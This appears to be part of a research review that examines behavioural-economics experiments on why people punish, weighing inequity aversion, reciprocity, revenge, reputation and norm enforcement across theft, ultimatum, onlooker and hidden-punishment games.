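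Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had already found punishment at 1:1 in three-player games in 2005. *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment* (Johnson, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) took this to suggest that people punish to enforce norms. Bone and Raihani objected that in a group of three, even a 1:1 fine can reduce the spread of incomes. Suppose two cooperators have 20 each and a free rider has 30. If one cooperator pays 5 to remove 5 from the free rider, the incomes become 15, 20 and 25, and their standard deviation falls from 4.7 to 4.1.

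Whether this counts as more equality depends on the measure. The three gaps between pairs of players add up to 20 before and after the fine. The punisher is still 10 behind the free rider and is now also 5 behind the other cooperator, so Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse player would not pay. The objection applies only to people who care about the spread of incomes in the whole group. The two-player game is still the cleaner test, because a 1:1 fine in that game cannot reduce inequality on any of these measures.

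The ratio can also help explain why people punish those who have done nothing wrong. If they do it to get ahead, they should stop when the fine is no larger than the fee. According to Bone and Raihani, this is what Falk and colleagues observed. In Bone and Raihani's own experiment, however, about as many victims punished innocent players at 1:1 as at 1:3, and Bone and Raihani suspected that some had made mistakes or misunderstood the game. Bone and colleagues thought that the frequent punishment of innocent players in India reflected competition for status, but they had used only 1:3 and suggested a test at 1:1.

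### Gaps without theft

In all the theft games, victims who fell behind had also lost money. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, objected that this left open whether people would punish someone for being ahead when they had lost nothing themselves. He gave 309 people in the United States 100 points each, worth 25 cents in total, and told them that a fictitious second player had taken 20 of their points, destroyed 20 of their points, or gained 20 points at nobody's expense. Participants could then remove 30 points from the other player for free. The table gives the percentage who did.

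| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | Both equal | Participant behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points from the participant | 39 | 47 | 75 |
| Destroyed 20 of the participant's points | 53 | 51 | 63 |
| Added 20 points to their own score | 19 | 14 | 18 |

When the other player had taken points, participants were significantly more likely to punish if the loss had left them behind, as in 2012. Falling behind had no significant effect in the other two rows. When the other player had gained without hurting anyone, few participants punished, whether or not they were behind.

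The 18 per cent in the bottom row is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's model. Punishing was free and would have turned a 20-point deficit into a 10-point lead. The model assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so it predicts that everyone with an α above zero would punish. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, that is 70 per cent of people.

The rows are not strictly comparable, though, because participants who fell behind after a theft were 40 points behind, while those who fell behind in the other two rows were only 20 behind. The fixed deduction of 30 points reduced the larger gap to 10 but turned the smaller one into a 10-point lead for the punisher. Each cell of the table also contains only about 35 people. Punishment was free, so the experiment measured who was willing to harm the other player but not who would have paid to do it.

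Marczyk suggested that the thief's wealth mattered because people are inclined to help the needy, and so are readier to let someone take from them if that person has less. If so, stealing from a richer victim is not really the same offence as stealing the same amount from an equal. But his participants did not rate the other player's behaviour as significantly more immoral when it left them with less than that player, which is some evidence against this explanation.

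*Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (Deutchman and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which 2,426 people in the United States played a two-player game. Payoff gaps did affect punishment, though not much. *The urge to punish is not only about revenge* (Deutchman, 2020), an article about the work, says that unfairness alone can upset people enough to make them punish those who benefit from it. If the effect is small, this finding is compatible with Marczyk's null result, because small effects take large samples to detect. For example, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in punishment from 10 to 15 per cent requires almost 700 people in each group.

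Raihani also worked on this experiment, nine years after concluding that punishers were not motivated by reciprocity. In 2019, Raihani and Bshary still thought the evidence showed that people respond to inequity at least as much as to losses.

### Random incomes

In the random-income game that Dawes, Fowler and colleagues published in 2007, the experimenters gave each member of a four-person group a different, random amount of money, so there was no misbehavior to punish. Each player could pay one unit to add three units to another player's income or remove three from it. People mostly took from the richest members and gave to the poorest. Simple spite does not predict this, because a spiteful person gains as much from harming a poor player as from harming a rich one.

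Marczyk offered another interpretation. Everyone in the group could also give money away, so players may have expected the rich to be stingy and punished them in advance. Johnson and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a version of the game in which players could only reduce incomes, so the rich had no gifts to withhold. They also reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Even so, 62 per cent of players paid to reduce somebody's income at least once in five rounds, and 31 per cent did so at least five times out of a possible fifteen. Richer players lost more, and the reductions did not fade as players gained experience, so early mistakes cannot account for them.

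The game may still exaggerate how much people care about random income gaps. Reducing incomes was the only thing players could do, and some may have done it because the experimenters seemed to expect it.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who level random incomes also punish free riders. The same participants played a public goods game in which the experimenters added random amounts to everyone's earnings, so that free riders were not always rich. For each participant, they measured how steeply reductions rose with the target's income in the random-income game, and how steeply punishment rose as the target contributed less in the public goods game. Participants whose first slope was one unit higher had a second slope half a unit higher on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.97, so the link is probably real, but it could be weak or strong.

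The analysis separated each person's response to income from their general readiness to harm others, so the link is not explained by people who punish everybody. Johnson and colleagues also tested whether players just wanted to win. When they compared the target's income with the punisher's own instead of the group's average, the link was no longer significant. They took this as evidence against competitive spite, which seems right. But the result also fits poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people compare others' incomes only with their own. The players seem to have cared about inequality across the whole group.

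The link between the games still does not show why anyone punished a free rider. Someone who believes that everyone should do their share and get their share could level random incomes and punish free riders to uphold that one rule. Johnson and colleagues replied that calling such people "moral" does not explain why the two behaviors go together. A general appeal to morality does not explain this, but a norm of equal sharing would.

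There is also evidence that people care about how a gap arose. In *Luck or merit?*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) let groups with unequal starting amounts vote on whether to set up a costly central system that punished free riding. Punishments large enough to deter free riders would have earned the poorer players more money and reduced inequality. The poorer players voted for them only when the starting amounts came from luck, not when they reflected merit. Marczyk had similarly predicted that inequality would matter less in individual punishment when people had earned their money. Fehr and Schmidt's formula includes only the size of the gap, not its origin.

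### Redistribution before punishment

If people punish free riders to level incomes, they should punish less when somebody else has already levelled them. Andersson and colleagues tested this in Nice with 320 participants in 80 groups, who played a single round of the public goods game from the first section. In half of the conditions everyone started with the same amount, and in the other half the members of each group started with 43, 146, 251 and 520 units. In some groups, a tax took the same proportion of everyone's money before the punishment stage and shared out the proceeds equally. Participants did not know about the tax or the punishment when they contributed, so neither could have influenced how much they gave.

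Contrary to the registered predictions, people who scored higher on inequity aversion did not punish free riders more, and the tax did not make them punish less. Total punishment was about the same in all four conditions. Participants who described themselves as inclined to return unkind treatment did punish more.

This is weaker evidence against inequity aversion than it may seem. Andersson and colleagues measured inequity aversion with the social value orientation task, in which people choose between ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. Their index places each person between preferring equal shares and preferring the largest possible total. A high score can therefore mean that someone cares a lot about equality or just that they care little about the total. The task also involves no offence or punishment, and Andersson and colleagues acknowledged that it might not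 capture the kind of inequity aversion that leads people to punish. The sample was large enough to detect small-to-medium effects, but the effect in the theft games may well be smaller.

It is also unclear how much inequality the tax removed. The article gives the rate as 1.3, which is probably a misprint. Under its formula, each player keeps (1 − τ) of their money and receives τ times the group's average, where τ (tau) is the tax rate. In the earlier example, three players have 270 units and a free rider has 510. A rate of 1.3 would leave the three with 348 each and the free rider with 276, so the tax would have moved the free rider from richest to poorest. A rate of 0.3 would leave them with 288 and 456, which preserves 70 per cent of the original gap. An inequity-averse player would then still have most of their reason to punish, so it would not be surprising if the tax made little difference.

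Andersson and colleagues found a possible sign of inequity aversion in an analysis that was not preregistered. When starting amounts were unequal and there was no tax, free riders received 3.1 more punishment points for every 100 units they owned. With the tax, they received only 0.7 more, and the effect was no longer significant. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each free rider's contribution. They suggested that inequity aversion leads people to punish only when inequality is severe.

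This result needs replication before it counts as strong evidence, and it fits inequity aversion less well than it appears to. Someone who pays to close gaps should pay in proportion to the remaining gap. A tax that shrank the gaps would then reduce total punishment but leave the extra punishment per 100 units unchanged. In Nice, total punishment stayed the same and the extra punishment per 100 units fell. That would make sense if people ignore small gaps, and if those who no longer saw a rich target spent the money on punishing poorer free riders instead.

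## Experiments that change the offender's intention or the victim

People who punish only because of the final payoffs should not care how those payoffs came about. Experimenters can therefore test for reciprocity by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying who, if anyone, chose them. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) did this with the ultimatum game. Some responders learned that the other player had proposed the split, some that a neutral person had set it, and some that a chance device had. Refusing $3 out of $10 costs the responder $3 and the other player $7 in all three cases, so inequity aversion and simple spite predict the same refusals in each. Intention-based reciprocity predicts refusals only when the player who would lose the $7 chose the split.

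Responders accepted much less when chance set the split than when the other player did. But they were not significantly more lenient when a neutral person set it than when the other player did. Revenge cannot explain this, because refusing would have hurt a player who had not chosen the split. Responders may have objected to anyone choosing an unfair split, whoever gained from it, which is closer to norm enforcement. The design had flaws. In two conditions, participants decided as both proposer and responder before they knew which role they would have. In one condition, the experimenters made the offers and paid participants a flat fee, so refusing cost them nothing.

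Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) used a game in which the first player can give the second up to six units, which the experimenters triple, or take up to six. The second player can then send money back or pay to punish, with each unit spent removing three from the first player. The first player chose the amount in one condition, and a random device chose it in the other. Second players spent more to punish thefts of every size when the first player had chosen them, but some also paid to punish thefts chosen by the device. Theories based only on payoffs cannot explain this difference, and theories based only on intentions cannot explain why anyone punished random thefts.

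A proposer's ignorance can also excuse an unequal offer. In a 1996 experiment, Kagel, Kim and Moser had players bargain over 100 chips. In one condition, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal divisions much more often when they knew that the proposer knew what the chips were worth.

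### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept a human proposer and varied the alternatives available to the proposer. In all four games, the proposer could offer an 8/2 split (8 for the proposer, 2 for the responder). The alternative was 5/5 in one game, 2/8 in another and 10/0 in a third, and the fourth game had no alternative. The 45 responders decided in advance how they would respond in every game.

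In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) used a separate questionnaire to ask 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of various splits of 10 Swiss francs on a scale from −100 to 100. The alternatives in the questionnaire did not exactly match those in the games, but the lower the 8/2 split's kindness rating, the more often responders refused it.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who refused 8/2 (per cent) | Kindness rating of 8/2 with similar alternatives |
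|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44 | −61 to −72 |
| 2/8 | 27 | −48 |
| None | 18 | −32 |
| 10/0 | 9 | −9 |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with an α above 1/3 refuses an offer of 2 out of 10, whatever the alternatives. Their distribution of α implies that 70 per cent of people would refuse in every row. The actual refusal rate was lower in every row and varied fivefold between rows, so dislike of the outcome cannot be the whole explanation.

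The simplest reciprocity formula, which compares an offer with the midpoint of the possible offers, does not fit either. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the midpoint is 3.5 when the alternative is 5/5 and 5 when it is 2/8. By this measure, offering 2 is twice as unkind when the alternative is 2/8, so more people should refuse it, but fewer did. Falk and Fischbacher argue that people do not expect others to put themselves at a disadvantage, so a proposer who does not take the smaller share has not shown any wish to be unfair.

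When the proposer had no alternative to the 8/2 split, 18 per cent of responders still refused it. This cannot be reciprocity in the sense of returning deliberate unkindness. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, took it as a sign that inequity aversion also leads people to refuse. But spite, or a rule that nobody should accept so little, would produce the same refusals. People also rated the 8/2 split as unkind even when the proposer could not have offered anything else, so some responders may feel mistreated by a person who had no choice and want to retaliate.

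If motives add up, reciprocity alone does not explain the 26-point difference between 44 and 18 per cent, because some of those responders refused only because they both disliked the gap and resented the proposer. For the 18 per cent, the outcome was reason enough to refuse, even without a hostile choice. Even they may have considered intentions, since half as many responders refused when the proposer had passed up 10/0, although with 45 responders that is a difference of only four people.

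### A failure to find the same difference

In *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, Cox and Deck had American students play the game in which 5/5 is the alternative to 8/2, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Cox and Deck found no sign of reciprocity. When the first player chose 8/2, 8 of 39 responders (21 per cent) punished, compared with 3 of 13 (23 per cent) when a coin flip determined it.

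The coin-flip group was so small that its true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 50 per cent. But chance does not easily explain why the share of responders who punished a deliberate 8/2 offer was significantly smaller than in the 2003 experiment. Cox and Deck first suspected that the strategy method explained the difference, so they asked 30 new responders to decide in advance, and 5 of them punished. They then presented the game as a sale in which the first player set a price. Of the 17 buyers, 7 refused the high price, which was not a significantly larger share than in the original game.

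They concluded that the wider context matters. Their participants saw one game, while those in the 2003 experiment saw four that differed only in the alternative. Privacy, currency and culture also differed between the experiments. Seeing the games together may have helped people notice a difference they cared about, or it may have suggested that the experimenters expected them to respond to that difference. The 2008 results are less open to this problem because each person took part in only one condition, so nobody could compare a chosen theft with a random one.

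### How much harm people want to do

The severity of punishment is another clue to the punisher's motive, as it was in Bone and Raihani's experiment. Nicklisch and Wolff studied it with an ultimatum game over €12. A responder who refused an offer kept half of it in one condition and a quarter in the other, and then chose freely how much the proposer would get. If a responder who keeps half refuses an offer of €4, the responder gets €2. An inequity-averse responder would then leave the proposer with €2 as well, while a reciprocal one would leave the proposer with nothing, because harsher punishment costs the responder no more.

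Depending on the condition, 16 to 17 per cent of the 153 responders behaved as inequity aversion predicts, and 18 to 38 per cent as the usual reciprocity theories predict. Many others left proposers more after better offers, though usually not an equal amount. People who punish like this may think that the penalty should fit the offence, since they want neither equality nor the greatest possible harm. This suggests that a norm governs how severely people punish, even when they punish out of resentment.

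### Punishment by onlookers

To separate reciprocity from norm enforcement, experimenters have to change who suffered. Changing the offender's intention is not enough, because someone who enforces a rule against selfishness has as much reason as the victim to excuse an accident.

Croson and Konow (2007), in *Double Standards*, varied both the offender's intention and whether the person responding was the victim. Either a first player or chance divided $10 between that player and a second. The experimenters then unexpectedly announced another $20 to be divided between the same two players. In some groups the second player divided it, and in others an onlooker did so for a fixed fee of $20. Onlookers responded more strongly to kind and unkind divisions than the players who had received them. Those players punished unkindness but did not reward kindness, whereas onlookers did both. People can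 therefore respond to how someone treated another person without having a grievance of their own, at least when responding costs them nothing.

Onlookers also pay to punish. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher published in 2004, a "dictator" with 100 units could give any amount to a recipient who had none and could not refuse. An onlooker with 50 units could then punish the dictator, who lost three units for each unit the onlooker spent. Almost two-thirds of onlookers punished dictators who gave less than half, and the less dictators gave, the more onlookers punished them. In a second game, up to about 60 per cent of onlookers punished players who failed to cooperate. Victims punished much more strongly than onlookers did, as one would expect if retaliation adds to whatever motivates onlookers.

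Fehr and Fischbacher interpreted the onlookers' punishment as enforcing norms of sharing and cooperation, but the onlookers in the dictator game were also poorer than a selfish dictator. If the dictator gives nothing, each unit the onlooker spends reduces the dictator's lead over the onlooker by two units and the onlooker's lead over the recipient by one. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, punishing is worthwhile if α + β/2 is above 1.

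The 40 per cent of people with an α of 1 or 4 would meet this condition if they minded being ahead at all. They would each spend 25 units, leaving themselves and the dictator with 25 each. Dictators would then lose 30 units on average, and in an early version of the experiment those who gave nothing did lose about 30 per cent. So a model without any norms can reproduce the average penalty, but it predicts that only 40 per cent of onlookers would punish, when almost two-thirds did.

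This explanation can fail at a different price. In *The effect of altruistic tendency on fairness in third-party punishment*, Sun, Tan and colleagues (2015) gave onlookers 50 yuan and showed them divisions of 100 yuan between two other people. Onlookers could pay 15 yuan to turn any division into 50/50. At 70/30, paying would leave the onlooker with less than either player, and no β below 1 makes that worthwhile under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Yet students who had mostly chosen equal splits in an earlier task paid in 14 out of 50 such rounds on average, and students who had mostly chosen selfish ones paid in 5. Either they cared about the gap between the two other people, or they enforced a rule of equal sharing. The experiment cannot separate these motives, because paying always produced the outcome that both favour.

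Simple spite could also explain punishment at 1:3, although a spiteful onlooker would punish fair dictators as readily as selfish ones. Concern for reputation could explain it too, even in an anonymous game. Onlookers who are richer than the offender, like those in the game that Claessens and colleagues used, have no reason to envy the offender.

### Selfishness and inequality

Selfish divisions are also unequal, so researchers need to include generous divisions to separate an onlooker's dislike of selfishness from a dislike of inequality. *Observing others give & take* (Blain, Marks and colleagues, 2022) included them, and showed 67 participants in London 240 divisions each, of between £1 and £15. In one experiment an allocator took part of another player's money, and in the other the allocator gave some away. Participants could remove money from the allocator for free. The allocators were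 computer programs, but more than three-quarters of participants said they had not suspected any deception.

Blain and colleagues measured selfishness as the percentage of the money that the allocator ended up with, and inequality as the difference between the two players' percentages. An allocator who keeps 80 per cent scores 80 for selfishness and 60 for inequality, while one who keeps 20 per cent scores 20 and 60. Above an even split, each extra point of selfishness adds two points of inequality, so selfish divisions alone cannot separate the effects of selfishness and inequality. Separating them requires generous divisions, which made up a fifth of the rounds in the taking experiment and two-fifths in the giving experiment.

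| | Selfish division | Equal division | Generous division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking: rounds with punishment (per cent) | 98 | 33 | 36 |
| Giving: rounds with punishment (per cent) | 87 | 13 | 22 |

The best of 30 statistical models included both selfishness and inequality. On a standardised scale, the effect of selfishness on punishment was about ten times that of inequality in the taking experiment (2.54 against 0.25), but less than twice as large in the giving experiment (1.69 against 0.99). A model fitted to one experiment predicted punishment in the other fairly well.

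"Inequality aversion" means something different here from the motive in Fehr and Schmidt's theory. An allocator who gives away 80 per cent is already the poorer player, and the money that participants removed went back to the experimenter. Punishing such an allocator therefore widened the payoff gap, which someone who wanted more equal payoffs would not do. Participants who punished unequal division seem more likely to have been enforcing a rule of equal sharing or expressing displeasure at the division.

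The effect of selfishness is also ambiguous, because the experiments measure selfishness only by the allocator's share of the money. An onlooker who resents other people's large gains would punish in the same pattern as one who condemns greed. The equal divisions are better evidence, since participants punished allocators who took half of someone's money more often than allocators who gave away half of their own. Different people took part in the two experiments, but the final payoffs were the same, which suggests that some participants were punishing the act of taking.

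### Does the experiment create the punishment?

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough argued in 2013 that researchers had overstated the case for altruistic third-party punishment. A typical experiment shows onlookers an unfair act and gives them little to do except punish it, which hints at what the experimenters want to see. Many experiments also use the strategy method, in which onlookers respond to an offence they have only imagined. In an experiment designed to avoid these problems, victims of unfair treatment punished the unfair player but witnesses did not. The witnesses reported more envy of that player's gains than moral anger. Another experiment suggested that people who only imagine witnessing unfairness overestimate how angry they would be.

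In 2016, Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand replied with experiments that varied how much money onlookers had and whether they decided in advance. Poorer onlookers reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected punishment, which was associated with anger and not with envy. These results answer two of the specific objections but not the complaint about hints, because the onlookers still took part in a game built around punishment. In 2018, Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough reported five experiments that used insults instead of unfair payments. People punished someone who had insulted them and, to a lesser degree, someone who had insulted a friend. They punished someone who had insulted a stranger in only one experiment, where they may have feared the disapproval of other bystanders.

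Defenders of the games can point out that choices in them are related to behaviour elsewhere. This suggests that something about the punisher carries over from one setting to another, but doesn't show that it is a concern for norms. Blain and colleagues cite studies in which people who punished as onlookers also tended to punish unfairness in other games. They also cite links between third-party punishment and sadism, a taste for dominance and a lack of empathy.

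The objection most weakens claims about how many people would punish on a stranger's behalf unprompted. It weakens comparisons between conditions less, as long as the prompt is equally strong in each. For example, a general hint that participants should punish does not explain why they punish a theft the offender chose more than one decided at random. But participants who see both kinds of theft may also guess that the experimenters expect a difference.

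### Punishing people who cooperate

If punishers are enforcing a norm, they should target people who break it. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported results from public goods games with punishment, played by comparable groups of participants in 16 cities. In some cities, people punished only those who had contributed less than they had. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low contributors, and in some places this cancelled the usual benefit of punishment for cooperation. Researchers call punishment of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher antisocial punishment.

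If the norm is to contribute, these punishers were not enforcing it by targeting people who broke it. But the definition of antisocial punishment also includes some hypocrites. A player who contributes 5 units out of 20 and punishes another for contributing 10 counts as antisocial, even if they sincerely think everybody else should contribute 20. Such hypocrisy cannot explain the punishment of people who contributed everything.

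Blain and colleagues suggest that inequality aversion may explain antisocial punishment, since someone who dislikes inequality much more than selfishness will punish generosity that creates a gap. In a public goods game, however, inequality aversion would discourage a free rider from punishing a high contributor, because the contributor already earns less. In the earlier example, the free rider has 510 units and each contributor has 270. If the free rider pays 10 units to remove 30 from a contributor, the gap between them grows from 240 to 260.

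Revenge is a more plausible explanation. The groups in the 16 cities stayed together for ten rounds, and players did not learn who had punished them. A free rider who lost money could reasonably suspect the high contributors and punish them in the next round, which is a form of reciprocity that treats the earlier punishment as the unkind act. But revenge cannot explain all punishment of innocent people. Bone and colleagues found that victims in India often punished players who had taken nothing, and those victims decided only once, so they had no earlier punishment to avenge.

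Some punishers may have wanted to get ahead of other players, since at a 1:3 ratio punishing costs the punisher less than the target. Others may have resented generous players for making them look bad, as people sometimes criticise those who do good. If a community shares that resentment and thinks nobody should stand out, punishing a high contributor enforces a norm, but not the one the experimenters had in mind.

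Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. They took their measure of civic norms from surveys, which is better than inferring a norm from the punishment itself. But the surveys asked about matters such as tax evasion, and people can tolerate tax evasion without having a rule against generosity. A weak norm of cooperation would explain why people did not punish free riders, but not why they paid to punish contributors.

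Onlookers could help separate these explanations, because an onlooker in a one-shot game has no earlier punishment to avenge and no contribution of their own that could look small next to a generous player's. If onlookers in a city still paid to punish high contributors, at 1:1 as well as at 1:3, a local rule against standing out would become a more likely explanation. The onlookers in London did sometimes punish generous allocators, but punishing cost them nothing.

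## Experiments that change who learns of the punishment

Experimenters can also keep the offence and the payoffs the same and change who finds out about the punishment. The possible audiences are the target, bystanders or future partners, and the experimenter. If a motive depends on one of these audiences, people should punish less when that audience will not find out.

| What the punisher wants | Who has to learn of the punishment |
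|---|---|
| To reform the offender | The target |
| To warn others against the same offence | Bystanders |
| To look trustworthy or dangerous to cross | Future partners or rivals |
| To do what the experimenter seems to expect | The experimenter |
| To make the offender pay for what they did | Nobody |
| To close a payoff gap, or to leave the target with less | Nobody |

Norm enforcement can involve more than one motive. Someone who wants to uphold a rule needs the target or other people to hear of the penalty, but someone who thinks rule-breakers deserve to lose money doesn't need anyone to know. People who want revenge don't need an audience either, though many would like the offender to know.

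### Punishment that the target never discovers

In most one-shot experiments the target learns of the fine, so a punisher can hope that the target will treat other people better after leaving the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed this possibility in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*. In their study, 111 men in Zurich played the punisher in a three-player game. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then decided whether to return 0, 25 or 50 per cent to one of the two, while a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher was a possible victim when the trustee decided his return, and an onlooker when the trustee decided the bystander's. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend them to reduce the trustee's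 payoff by 2 francs for each franc spent.

In the open condition, the trustee received a message about the punishment. In the hidden condition, trustees received no message and could not tell from their final payment whether they had lost anything, because they did not know how much they had received or how much the computer had returned. Punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference before they started. Each punisher played 54 games with different people, and one randomly drawn game counted for payment.

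Punishers were harsher on trustees who returned none of the money than on those who returned some, even when the punishment was hidden. The table shows the effect of the trustee's return on punishment as Cohen's d, a standardised measure on which 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Open punishment | Hidden punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims: whether they punished | 1.08 | 0.61 |
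| Victims: how much they spent | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Onlookers: whether they punished | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Onlookers: how much they spent | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The evidence is weakest for the amounts onlookers spent on hidden punishment, where the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Both victims and onlookers punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out.

Hidden punishment cannot teach the trustee or warn anyone else, but it can satisfy retribution, inequity aversion or spite. Crockett and colleagues therefore added games in which the computer chose both returns. Punishers spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had, although the payoffs were the same. Inequity aversion and spite cannot explain that difference.

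The remaining motive is retribution, which can mean two things here. A victim may want to return unkindness, while an onlooker must think that the trustee deserves to lose money for treating somebody else badly. Victims imposed more hidden punishment than onlookers when the trustee had returned nothing, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the computer had returned nothing. This again suggests that a personal grievance adds to the motives victims share with onlookers.

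The extra punishment in the open condition is harder to interpret. Punishers may have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson or, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledged, to make the trustee feel bad as well as lose money. *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) reports an earlier experiment that helps somewhat. In it, 192 people in Bonn and Jerusalem played eight rounds, each with a different partner. The proposer chose between a 5/5 and an 8/2 split of 10 points. Responders refused the 8/2 split 41 per cent of the time when proposers saw each refusal, and 23 per cent of the time when they did not (p = 0.051).

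The researchers thought that responders were building a group reputation for toughness, so that proposers would make better offers to the next responder. The decline in refusals over the session fits this explanation. When proposers saw the refusals, the rate fell from 40 per cent in the first four rounds to 29 per cent in the last four, and by the last two rounds the two conditions hardly differed. The published version, *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (2004), also reports this convergence. Responders have no reason to teach proposers when no more offers are coming, but those who simply liked proposers to know of the refusal would have liked it just as much in the last round. However, there were only six sessions per condition, and refusal rates in the open sessions ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

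Abbink and colleagues did not hide the refusals completely, because proposers learned their total earnings at the end and could work out how many offers had failed. Proposers could do the same in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), where they saw only their total after 48 games. Responders in that experiment refused 33 per cent of 80/20 offers. So people often refuse when they cannot teach a particular proposer anything, but only Crockett and colleagues made sure that the target would never learn of the punishment.

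Hidden punishment could also help explain why some people punish cooperators. They may be enforcing a local rule against standing out, in which case they should want the cooperator to know about the penalty. A few punishers in Zurich fined trustees who had returned half, but they spent no more when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues took this as a sign that the punishers wanted to do harm rather than communicate a norm. Such cases were very rare, so the test would be more informative in places where people often punish cooperators.

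### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their own share. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues compared this game with the ultimatum game and with a private version in which the proposer never learned of the refusal. Responders refused 60 to 70 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, 30 to 40 per cent in the impunity game, and a similar share in the private version.

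Such a refusal shows that people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the proposer's payoff, though it isn't strictly punishment, since nobody else loses money. If the proposer keeps 8 out of 10, refusing the other 2 widens the gap from 6 to 8, so an inequity-averse responder should accept. Spite and reciprocity give no reason to refuse either, because the fine is zero. Of the formulas given earlier, only those with a fixed benefit from the act itself can explain the refusal. A responder may value refusing to go along with an unfair division, or may want to feel like someone who does not put up with one.

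Yamagishi and colleagues proposed that anger commits people to act consistently whatever the immediate consequences, which over time gives them a reputation for consistency. They later offered a related explanation in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012). People who refused unfair offers were no more cooperative or generous in other games, and their answers to questions suggested that they were trying not to accept an inferior status. This report's five motives do not include that one, so a model limited to them would have to attribute the refusals to something else.

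Other researchers disagree about how common private refusals are. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, responders refused only 6.5 per cent of unfair offers in the impunity game. Responders reported more anger at these offers than at the same offers in the ultimatum game, yet accepted them far more often. Buskens and colleagues concluded that people refuse in order to affect the proposer's payoff, not because anger overrides their preferences. They also criticised the 2009 experiments for using the strategy method or predetermined offers, which might have made responders doubt that a real person's money was at stake. A weakness of their own design is that participants switched between the two games every 12 rounds, which may have drawn attention to how pointless a refusal was in the impunity game.

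A larger study, *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025), gives intermediate results. Online participants in the United States stated the smallest share of 10 cents they would accept. In the first of two experiments, with 1,542 people, the average was 4.0 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.1 in the private impunity game. In the second, with 1,030 people from another website and a sum of 10 pence, the averages were 4.0 and 3.4. But when the instructions asked people to do what they thought was morally right, the average rose to 4.2 in the impunity game and hardly changed in the ultimatum game.

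This suggests that some private refusals express a personal rule about what to accept. The stakes were tiny, though, and people named their limits before seeing an offer, so they could stand on principle while giving up very little. Private refusals at higher stakes would better show how much they value the principle. For now, the evidence that such refusals exist is stronger than any estimate of how common they are. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* also reports private refusals at a rate clearly above zero but below the rate in public.

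### Bystanders and the experimenter

The experimenter is an audience in nearly every experiment, even when the players are anonymous to one another. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (2007), removed this audience for some participants and added a larger one for others. Students at the University of Pennsylvania saw the result of a prisoner's dilemma that other students had played. One player had cooperated and ended up with nothing, and the other had defected and gained $30. Each onlooker had $10 and could spend any of it to reduce the defector's payoff, by $3 for every $1 spent.

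In the anonymous condition, onlookers sealed the money in envelopes and dropped one into a closed box as they left, so nobody could know what any individual had done. In another condition, an experimenter outside the room counted how much each had spent. In a third, onlookers knew they would have to stand up and announce their decision to about 15 other participants.

| Who would know | Onlookers who punished (per cent) | Average spending |
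|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 65 | $2.54 |
| The experimenter and the other participants | 67 | $3.17 |

Onlookers spent significantly more in both observed conditions than in the anonymous one. Adding the other participants to the audience made no significant further difference, so a single experimenter may produce most of the effect. At least one person in the third condition lied when announcing the outcome. An earlier trust-game experiment gave a similar but less clear result, with 38 per cent punishing anonymously and 47 per cent punishing when the experimenter would know.

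The groups were small, with 19 to 31 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But participants doing what the experimenters seemed to want would not easily explain it, because each person saw only one condition and would have had to guess what happened in the others to produce the expected difference. Punishing to impress the experimenter is not a problem for the study, because it is a form of reputation-seeking, which Kurzban and colleagues wanted to detect.

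Victims may care less about being watched. In 1995, Bolton and Zwick had pairs of players bargain over $4. If the first player chose an unequal split, such as $3.40 and $0.60, the second could accept it or leave both with nothing. Hiding the second player's choice from the experimenters made little difference to how often second players refused. Bolton and Zwick called the effect of being observed weak compared with people's willingness to punish unfair treatment.

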